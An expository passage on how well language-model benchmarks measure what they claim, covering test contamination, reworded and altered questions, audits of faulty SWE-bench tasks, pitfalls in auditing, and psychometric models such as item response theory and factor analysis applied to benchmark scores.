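The clearest early experiment of this kind used GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues had people write a new set, GSM1k, of more than a thousand problems in the same style, without help from language models. They matched the two sets on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people could solve, so they had a much stronger answer than the ImageNet team to the objection that the new questions were harder.

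Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading ones lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to produce the text of the old problems word for word. Models that were more likely to do so tended to lose more, as one would expect if they had partly memorised the test. But even those models solved many of the new problems, which could not have been in their training data, so memorisation had raised their scores but did not account for most of what they could do.

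Researchers can also test a model on questions published after its developer finished collecting training data. Jain and colleagues did this in *LiveCodeBench* (2024), which records the publication date of each programming problem. They found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did markedly worse on problems from the website LeetCode dated September 2023 or later, around when the company was releasing its models. This drop doesn't prove that the earlier problems were in the training data, because the site may have started to publish harder problems that autumn. Researchers can check by comparing models with different cut-off dates. If they all do worse on problems from the same month onward, the problems probably changed, and if each does worse on problems published after its own cut-off, contamination is the better explanation.

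Reddy M and Karmakar looked for contamination without writing new questions. They searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found that 13.8% had much of their text online together with the correct answer. They then hid parts of the questions from six models. In one task the models had to supply the original wording of a missing wrong answer, and they reproduced it exactly 14% of the time on average. This is fairly good evidence of memorisation, though some options follow a pattern that makes the missing one easy to guess. In the other task the models had to restore a word missing from the question, and they did so 47% of the time. That is much weaker evidence, because anybody can complete "water boils at 100 ___ Celsius" without having seen it before. Reddy M and Karmakar combine the two tasks and conclude that 72.5% of the questions show signs of memorisation, which is probably far too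 high.

### Other numbers, other words

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. If a model solves a problem by working out the steps, changing the names should make no difference, and changing the numbers should make little. The models' scores varied noticeably from one set of versions to another and were mostly lower than on the original problems.

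Mirzadeh and colleagues also added remarks that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Remarks like this cut accuracy by up to 65%.

The result shows that these models, all from 2024 or earlier, did not reliably separate relevant from irrelevant facts. It's less clear that they were only matching patterns and could not reason, as many people concluded. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a child who has learned that every number in a school problem is there for a reason might also subtract the five kiwis.

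Researchers have since tried alterations on newer models and harder material. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a test of 38 language models on problems from a graduate economics exam, some of them altered. The models averaged 58.7% on the unaltered versions, ranging from 27.4% to 83.4%. Accuracy over all 45,402 scored responses, including those to altered versions, was 52.5%, so the alterations lowered it. The experimenters asked the models each question in five separate rounds. Even when the text was unaltered and they asked for no explanation, a model changed its final answer an average of 0.7 times over the five rounds. If they had asked each version only once, they could easily have mistaken some of this instability for an effect of the alterations.

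Reddy M and Karmakar's own rewording experiment is harder to rely on. GPT-4o rewrote 100 MMLU questions in two ways, once in entirely different words and once so that the question described its subject instead of naming it. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the first version and 7.0 on the second. But the second version adds a step for people as well as models, such as working out that "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation" is Lincoln. GPT-4o's score rose by 8.9 points on the first version, which it had written. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% on the originals, little better than guessing among four options, so the scoring was probably faulty. The fall on the second version is also 7.0 points when averaged by model but 11.5 when averaged by subject, though the two figures should nearly match because each subject has about the same number of questions.

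A change of wording can also affect which questions a model gets right. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 fairly small open models on 2,365 school science questions, each in 32 formats that varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. The researchers calculated how well a single format identifies the questions a model tends to get wrong, on a scale where 1 means that the same questions would be hard for it in every format. The values ran from 0.04 to 0.65. The lowest values mean little because the smallest models were mostly guessing, but even models with about seven billion parameters reached at most 0.65. A developer who sees such a model fail questions on magnetism in one format should therefore try other formats before concluding that it doesn't understand magnetism.

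### Explaining a concept and using it

An experimenter can also keep the subject the same and change what the model has to do with it. Mancoridis and colleagues did this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They asked models to define each concept and then to use it by recognising, producing or editing examples. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time but were much less reliable at applying the concepts they had defined. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, and when asked about that word, it correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

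Mancoridis and colleagues use this to explain why exams can work for people and fail for models. An examiner can't ask a student everything about a concept, so they choose a few questions that a student who had misunderstood it would probably get wrong. Choosing those questions depends on knowing how people misunderstand things. A student who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise a rhyme, so the examiner doesn't need to test both. If models go wrong in ways that people don't, a correct definition doesn't show that the model can apply the concept.

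The experiment shows that defining a concept and applying it have to be tested separately, at least for models like these. It doesn't show that the models understood nothing, since they often did apply the concepts correctly. Later models may apply concepts as reliably as they define them, but someone would have to test them on both tasks to know.

*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell based on a 2025 lecture, describes the opposite mismatch. Mitchell's group gave people and three reasoning models puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule, and asked them to produce the next grid and state the rule. When the models' grids were correct, their stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the remaining cases, the models stated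 a rule that did not fit the examples, or one that fitted them without using the concept the puzzle was meant to test. Scoring only the grids would have missed this. However, a stated rule is also only an output, and a model may have used a better rule than the one it stated.

### Humanity's First Exam

Most of these experiments used questions that some people would find difficult. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark of questions that nearly anyone can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. To pass a family under the strictest measure, a model has to give 16 correct answers in a row, four to each question.

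On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. Given several tries, they solved every family. But they averaged only 85.8% on the strict measure, where the weakest model scored 18.6%. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

Occasional slips anywhere in the test don't explain the gap between 97% and 86%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a small number of families, where it sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. A user who can find out which kinds of question those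 are can check the answers to them or avoid asking them, which wouldn't be possible if the errors were scattered at random.

The percentages don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This excludes easy questions that all five models answered correctly every time, which may be the great majority. The same selection complicates comparisons over time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over six months. Some of that is presumably real improvement, but some earlier failures were bad luck, and a new model would do better on those questions even if it were no more reliable.

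### When people fail altered questions too

People get easy questions wrong as well. Faisal reports that for Humanity's First Exam, at least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly before it could enter the final set. Even on these questions, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. The strict measure cannot easily be applied to people, because a person who sees the same question four times remembers the earlier answer, whereas a model starts afresh each time.

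People also answer inconsistently when a question is reworded, or even when it is repeated exactly. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares nine language models with people who took surveys. When a personality questionnaire contained the same item twice, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with 54% for the model Qwen and 99% for Gemma. When questions about values were reworded, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models always did. These questions have no correct answers, so the results measure only consistency. But they show that consistency is weak evidence of understanding, since the predictor that answered "2.006 seconds" for every pendulum was also perfectly consistent.

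Human errors seem to be a mixture of slips and settled misunderstandings. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 70 people answered questions about everyday situations, such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali if Ali faces the city and then turns right. (It is to Ali's left.) Later in the session, the researchers repeated the questions that each person had got wrong, expecting that people would usually correct slips but repeat misunderstandings. The second answers were moderately consistent with the first, more so for some kinds of question than for others.

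A fall in a model's score on altered questions doesn't by itself show that the model lacks an ability that people have. Researchers can learn more by also giving people both the original and the altered questions. Suppose a model falls from 95% to 80% when someone adds irrelevant remarks. If people fall from 90% to 75%, the remarks probably made the questions harder for everyone. If people stay at 90%, the remarks affect the model but hardly affect people, and the model's original score overstated how well it would cope with ordinary variation.

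Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran such a comparison after a 2023 paper found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. In a typical problem, the task is to change *pqrs* in the same way that *abc* was changed into *abd*. They gave people and several GPT models the same problems with the alphabet in a different order, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Recht and colleagues made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, for which they had also built a new test set. Average human accuracy hardly changed on the new images, including those on which the models did worst, so those images were harder for the models in particular.

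Comparing models with people can't settle every question. The 70 people and the models in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* might make the same mistake for different reasons. A hospital that wants to know how often a model will misread a letter needs the model's error rate on varied letters. It needs the nurses' error rate only to decide whether nurses or the model should read the letters.

The alterations are also open to challenge. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which babies watched one puppet help a climbing puppet up a hill and another push it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper, and the experimenters concluded that babies prefer helpful behaviour. In 2012 another group pointed out that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original study's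 first author replied in 2015 that the second group's puppets had made the climber's goal harder to see. In 2024, researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more babies and found no significant preference. Mitchell regrets that such exchanges are rare in AI, where an altered benchmark is seldom altered again.

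## Reviews and audits of benchmark content

Researchers can also examine a benchmark by reading it. They can check the answer key, notice which topics are missing, and compare the questions with the makers' claims about the benchmark. They can do most of this without running experiments on models.

### What 445 papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The search started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in their titles or abstracts. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out papers that did not seem to present a suitable new benchmark, which left 522, and human reviewers made the final selection. In a check on 50 papers, GPT-4o mini kept eight of the nine that belonged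 in the review, so the full screening probably missed some. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

The 29 reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, though about half of these definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to (construct validity), and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

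A missing margin of error is fairly easy to fix, because anyone who knows the score and the number of questions can calculate a rough one. A missing argument for validity is harder to supply. The 53.4% may also be too high, since reviewers asked whether a paper had assessed its benchmark's validity, not whether the assessment was good. A paper could qualify by pointing out that its tasks came from real programming work.

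These percentages are imprecise. A second reviewer independently coded 46 of the papers, and the two reviewers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined what it measured. If each had answered "yes" at random for 78% of papers, they would have agreed about 66% of the time. They also agreed 54% of the time on whether a paper assessed validity. The review is good evidence that many papers say little about validity, but it can't show whether the share is 40% or 60%.

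*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from the review that a systematic lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". But a benchmark, like Borsboom's thermometer, may measure the right thing even if nobody has argued that it does. *The Benchmark Trap* also accuses benchmarks of overselling. Bean and colleagues' reviewers judged that the claims fitted the paper's own definition in 435 cases and didn't in 18, and here they agreed with each other 93% of the time. (A vague definition is easy to fit, of course.)

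Reading a benchmark's questions can also show which claims it can support. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics but less well supported as a test of logical reasoning.

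### The museum of everything

Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure general ability, and that adding more tasks would not help. They compare such benchmarks to the museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book, which gave their paper its title. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Grover, a puppet, walks through its Carrot Room and Tall Hall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

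The researchers who built GLUE, a collection of language tasks, gathered 30 task proposals by informally surveying colleagues. They rejected some for practical reasons, such as licensing problems or models already doing too well on them. The final tasks are all in English and don't properly cover negation or what speakers imply without saying it. A high GLUE score therefore doesn't by itself support the claim that a model understands language.

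The other part is an argument in principle that no finite dataset can represent a general ability. This is too strong if it means that a finite test can never support a broader claim. A driving test on a few roads can justify a licence for all roads, because examiners know how people's driving skills are related. The argument is stronger against benchmarks, because nobody yet knows how language models' abilities are related.

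The usual reply is that a limited test can still support a limited claim. In Salaudeen and colleagues' example, Olympiad results are reasonable evidence about textbook linear algebra. Raji and colleagues largely agree, since they recommend benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear scope. They would study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a model's errors or systematically writing test items to cover each part of a skill. Freiesleben and Zezulka still see a role for broad benchmarks, because people use language models for far more tasks than anyone can test one by one. That is a good reason to want a broad benchmark, but its makers would still have to show that the score is informative about all those tasks.

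*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that lets users check whether benchmarks cover a task they care about. It takes a description of the task and finds matching questions in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. When the researchers changed "programming in Python" to "programming in Go", another programming language, the number of matches fell sharply. A company that writes its software in Go therefore has little reason to rely on a general "programming" score from these collections, even if the models write excellent Go.

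### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Each of its 500 tasks comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the program as it was before the repair, and has to change the code. Two sets of hidden tests then check the result. Tests in one set fail on the old program and should pass once the bug is gone. Tests in the other set passed before and should still pass, which catches changes that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. (Whether the project's maintainers would accept the change is a separate matter.)

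OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older collection and keeping 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. The auditors chose the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

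They found that 59.4% of these tasks, or 82, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model. In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one of these, the task is to make a program show Python's type hints in the diagrams it draws. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In 26 tasks, the tests were too broad. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

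The auditors looked where faults of this kind were most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If o3 solved a task in all 64 attempts, the task's tests can't reject every reasonable solution. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks.

An audit that selects tasks a model failed can also easily miss the opposite fault, tests so weak that wrong solutions pass. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote plausible but incorrect solutions and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the solutions from the 30 leading systems that had previously passed. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Stricter tests can also be unfair, so they need the same scrutiny as the originals.

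### Scores above the ceiling

If no correct solution could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The leading model's 80.9% would then be about 97% of that maximum. The six-point rise over the previous six months equals 30 tasks, far fewer than the 82 faulty ones.

But scores kept rising. By September 2026 the top score was 97.0%, or 485 of the 500 tasks, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). The auditors had considered 82 of the tasks nearly impossible, and the top system must have passed at least 67 of those, even if it solved all 418 others. The auditors may have been too pessimistic about some of them, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement, such as the name of a function. The answers may also have been in the model's training data.

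There is direct evidence of this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that this setting had been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test what three models from different companies could reproduce from the benchmark. All three could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone.

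OpenAI stopped reporting the score. Near the ceiling, a higher score may mostly show that a model knows more about the later history of these 12 projects. That knowledge helps someone who works on Django, but not a company whose private code no model was trained on.

None of this shows that the models can't fix bugs. Narrow and wide tests reject correct work and so understate the models' ability, while weak tests and contamination overstate it. Reading the tasks doesn't reveal which effect is larger for a given model. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, cite the audit in arguing that artificial general intelligence is impossible. The audit does weaken the inference from benchmark scores to general intelligence, but they also write of the models' "inability to cope with novel situations", which it did not test. To show that, researchers would have to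 give models new tasks with fair tests and see them fail.

### Four counts for one benchmark

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark with longer tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, while teams of five engineers per task put the number at 249.

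Other researchers have counted faults differently. *One to More, More to One* (2026) excludes only tasks with published evidence of a specific fault. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected edition, 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding which suspected faults were real.

| Audit | What it counted | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* | Tasks with published evidence of a fault | 113 | 15% |
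| OpenAI, researcher with AI agents | Broken tasks | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 249 | 34% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Tasks repaired or removed | 480 | 66% |

The audits' results differ partly because they count different things as faults. The corrected edition, for example, also deals with instructions that give away the hidden tests. The remaining differences come from judgement. OpenAI's engineers thought that 9.4% of tasks had tests too weak to catch incomplete solutions, while the researcher and agents put the figure at 4.1%. People can also disagree about whether a competent programmer would have worked out an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. The estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken is therefore much less definite than a count of failed tests.

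Auditors can reduce the role of judgement by demonstrating each fault. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks, by two families of AI models. When a model flagged a test as too strict, it had to write a different solution and show that the test rejected it. The auditing models never saw how often other models had solved a task, so a low pass rate couldn't influence them. But a language model still judged whether the rejected solution was reasonable. And if neither family flagged a part of a test, the audit cleared that part without running it.

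### How an audit can go wrong

Audits that alter the questions and rerun the models have more hidden places for mistakes. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds of failure they ran into when they tried such an audit on five safety benchmarks with two small open models. Changing a question's format or wording should have little effect on the score, while changing its meaning should usually have a clear effect. They divided the average effect of the changes in meaning by the larger of the average effects of format and wording, or by 0.01 if both were smaller than that. A high ratio suggests that the benchmark responds more to meaning than to format or wording.

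In the first failure, some of the changes never reached the model. The software relabelled the answer options in one place, but the scoring program built its questions in another. On two benchmarks, none of the relabelling reached the model, although a check in the wrong place had put the loss below 2%. The unchanged scores could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model was robust to relabelling.

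Another fault was in a program that extracted answers from the models' written replies. It could read only 44% of one model's replies on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and marked the rest wrong. Formatting the replies so that they were easier for the program to read would have raised the score even if the answers were no better.

Scoring rules also caused problems. CrowS-Pairs matches a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, and the scoring program had recorded the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. A model that preferred the stereotype almost every time therefore scored 99%, which appeared to show excellent fairness.

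A fourth failure was that the analysis calculated margins of error as if a model's answers to the original and altered questions were unrelated, and so lost the advantage of comparing them item by item. Li and colleagues have weaker evidence for this failure because they did not compare the two methods on the same data.

The fifth was a mistake of interpretation. BBQ, a test of social bias, changes which group a question is about, and a fair model should give the same answer. One model's score did not change at all, giving a ratio of zero. This would normally suggest a broken benchmark, but it could also mean that the model was perfectly fair. The model got only 34% of the three-option questions right, though, which is close to chance, so it may hardly have been using the questions at all.

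Li and colleagues propose six checks for such audits. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because two of the checks were not yet in place. They draw no conclusion about whether the five benchmarks are valid and don't claim that their findings apply to other kinds of audit. They also ask auditors to publish a record of every fault they find and how it changed the results.

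Such a record should also cover repairs, because a repair can introduce new errors. While fixing the lost changes, Li and colleagues introduced an error into the scoring of ToxiGen, a test of recognising hate speech. The program searched for the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic" among only the 50 most likely next tokens, usually found neither, and defaulted to the more common answer. As a result, changes in format and wording had zero effect, while changes in meaning had an effect of 0.2, giving a seemingly strong ratio of 20. They found the error only when they looked at the probabilities behind the score.

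## Statistical models of ability and correlations between benchmarks

By reading a benchmark, an auditor can find wrong answer keys and missing topics, but can seldom tell whether two benchmarks called "reasoning" measure the same thing. The scores can help answer that. For more than a century, psychologists have built formulas that relate people's test answers to an ability nobody can observe, and researchers now apply the same formulas to language models. A formula that fit well would supply a small part of the theory that opaque models lack, because people could use it to predict how a model will do on some questions from its answers to others.

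### Two formulas for ability

The older formula comes from classical test theory:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the "true score" and ε is random error. The theory assumes that the error is unrelated to the true score and averages zero, so a test-taker's average over many equivalent tests would be close to θ. Jo and Wilson point out that nearly everyone who publishes a benchmark score relies on this theory without mentioning it, by treating the share of right answers as the model's ability and counting every question equally.

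A true score in this theory can still be inaccurate. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, the average of a hundred weighings will also be two kilograms too high, and that average is the true score. Averaging cancels only the errors that vary from one weighing to the next.

Item response theory gives each question properties of its own. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ answers question i correctly is

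Pᵢ(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aᵢθ − bᵢ)))

Here bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and raising it lowers everyone's chance of a right answer. The question's discrimination, aᵢ, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. For a question with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, the chance rises from 50% at ability 0 to 88% at ability 1. If the discrimination is 0.5 instead, the chance rises only to 62%, so the examiner learns much less from a right answer.

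Suppose a test has two questions of each kind, and two models each get half the test right:

| | Questions with discrimination 2 | Questions with discrimination 0.5 | Accuracy | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 of 2 right | 0 of 2 right | 50% | 0.86 |
| Model B | 0 of 2 right | 2 of 2 right | 50% | −0.86 |

The estimate is the ability that makes the model's answers most probable. Model A's answers have a probability of 11% if its ability is 0.86, 6% if it is 0, and less than 1% if it is −0.86. A is tied under classical test theory but well ahead under item response theory, because models of almost any ability may get the weakly discriminating questions right or wrong.

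Researchers usually estimate each question's discrimination from the answers of many models. A question gets a high value if models that do well on other questions get it right and models that do badly on them get it wrong. A different group of models might give different values, which would change the estimated abilities of A and B even though their answers stayed the same. In a simpler version of the theory, all questions discriminate equally, and A and B tie again. Eight answers can't show which version is right, so whether A comes out better than B depends on which version researchers choose.

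### Four theories of the same answers

Jo and Wilson tested how much such choices matter. They gave eight tasks to seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The tasks included choosing which of two words rhymes with a third, spotting the sarcastic sentence, and picking the film most like four others. They then analysed the answers under four theories.

Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but item response theory separated them more clearly, with fewer questions. One Qwen model was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category. Item response theory gave it a higher ability estimate for the category questions because they were harder.

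The remaining two theories divide ability into skills. A cognitive diagnostic model starts from a list of the skills that each question requires. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. In the version Jo and Wilson used, a test-taker who has every required skill answers correctly unless they slip, and one who lacks any of them can only guess:

P(correct) = 1 − s with all the skills, and g without them

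where s is the chance of a slip and g the chance of a lucky guess. (For their experiment they let each skill vary by degrees instead of being present or absent.) A Bayesian network adds links between skills, so that having one makes another more or less likely.

The two skill theories produced different estimates of social reasoning. The AI models did badly at recommending films, and the diagnostic model could account for this only with a lower estimate of their social reasoning. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge, which could explain part of the poor performance, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. Jo and Wilson had drawn up both lists of skills beforehand, and both analyses used the same answers from the AI models. Giving the AI models a short description of each film could help show which explanation is better. If their recommendations improved a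 great deal, they had probably lacked knowledge.

Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state what a higher score is supposed to mean, and to check whether their conclusions hold under another plausible theory. They don't claim that any of the four theories is correct. They accept that some developers may only need a quick number that goes up when a model improves, but observe that other people later repeat the number as evidence about ability or safety.

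All four theories treat whatever ability doesn't explain as random error. This is fairly reasonable for people, since a tired student may misread any question and such slips roughly cancel out over a long exam. A model's sensitivity to wording is not random in this way, because a benchmark's questions usually share a style.

Jo and Wilson measured the effect of wording by asking each question in 20 phrasings. Average accuracy across the phrasings differed from accuracy on the original wording by up to 15 percentage points. On the rhyming task, the original wording understated the accuracy of one Llama model and overstated that of a Qwen and a Gemma model. Because the direction depended on the model, subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct for wording. On a task about cause and effect, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one on the original wording but lower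 across the varied phrasings. In a brief trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the differences were generally smaller, at most about 8 points on the film task.

### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

Someone who doubts that a test measures anxiety can compare its scores with those of other tests. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske named two properties to look for. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different constructs. Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary test had both, since its scores correlated with an existing anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class.

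Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Benchmarks with similar aims shared a label, such as "reasoning", "bias" or "refusal". The researchers then excluded four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four whose results depended heavily on how the models formatted their answers. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

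Scores on benchmarks of the same capability were mostly correlated, but scores on safety benchmarks often were not. Among those labelled "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias", many pairs had correlations near or below zero. A model's good rank on one bias benchmark is therefore little reason to expect a good rank on another. The benchmarks may still be well made, because a label like "refusal" can cover more than one behavior. For example, a model may refuse to help with weapons but agree to write insults, so two good tests of refusal could give different results.

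Desai and colleagues checked this result with the simpler version of item response theory. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether individual answers would be right, once assuming a single ability behind both benchmarks and once assuming a separate ability for each. They then measured how often the predictions gave a right answer a higher probability of being right than a wrong one. Assuming separate abilities raised this figure by about 1.2 percentage points for capability benchmarks with the same label and 3.2 for safety benchmarks with the same label.

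The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because they also agreed with benchmarks that had different labels. Modelling separate abilities improved the predictions by 1.6 points for two reasoning benchmarks, and by only 1.1 points for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. On this evidence, the two labels don't measure different abilities, or at least none that these scores can separate. Summarisation was the only capability that was distinct from the others.

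Using separate abilities for one pair of safety labels, refusal and over-refusal, improved the predictions by 6.2 points. A refusal benchmark tests whether a model turns down harmful requests, and an over-refusal benchmark tests whether it avoids turning down harmless ones. Models that did better on the first tended to do worse on the second, as one would expect if some models are more cautious than others.

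Benchmarks can also correlate because they use the same method. Results for gender bias and racial bias from a single benchmark correlated more strongly than results for gender bias from two different benchmarks. Desai and colleagues estimated how well a shared label and a shared answer format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks, and format had twice the weight (0.275 against 0.138). When they grouped benchmarks only by whether a language model marks the answers, a shared label no longer predicted a higher correlation. Perhaps the marking models give higher marks to a certain style of answer, whatever the question is about.

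The most practical finding concerns BBQ, the test of social bias that Li and colleagues had trouble auditing. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reads carelessly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, and a higher score may only mean that the model reads more carefully.

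This comparison has two weaknesses, which Desai and colleagues partly acknowledge. The other bias benchmarks don't agree well with one another, so BBQ's disagreement with them is not strong evidence against it. A benchmark may also correlate with reasoning benchmarks simply because stronger models do better on nearly everything, and the analysis did not remove this effect. But the method doesn't relabel every benchmark, since it left OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, firmly under its original label. The gym question also makes the suspicion about BBQ plausible without any statistics.

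### One factor, and what it may stand for

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. He proposed that a single general factor lay behind all of them. Factor analysis, the method that grew from this idea, looks for a few unobserved quantities that could account for many correlations. With one factor, the standardised score of model j on benchmark i is

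Bᵢⱼ = λᵢFⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where Fⱼ is the model's value on the factor and εᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that benchmark. The number λᵢ, called a loading, measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 produce correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, and the analyst works backwards from the correlations to the loadings.

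The calculation doesn't show what F is. Suppose two benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with model size and nothing else connects them. They will correlate with each other at 0.49, and an analyst who has only the scores will find a factor but be unable to tell that it is just model size.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this possibility with the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles, detecting sarcasm and counting objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance shared among the tasks. Model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this factor. When Kearns fitted a curve to predict each task's scores from model size and subtracted those predictions, the average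 correlation fell to 0.48.

So size explains part of the agreement, but not most of it. Some of the rest may come from the amount or quality of the training data, which the number of parameters doesn't measure, and some may come from a real ability.

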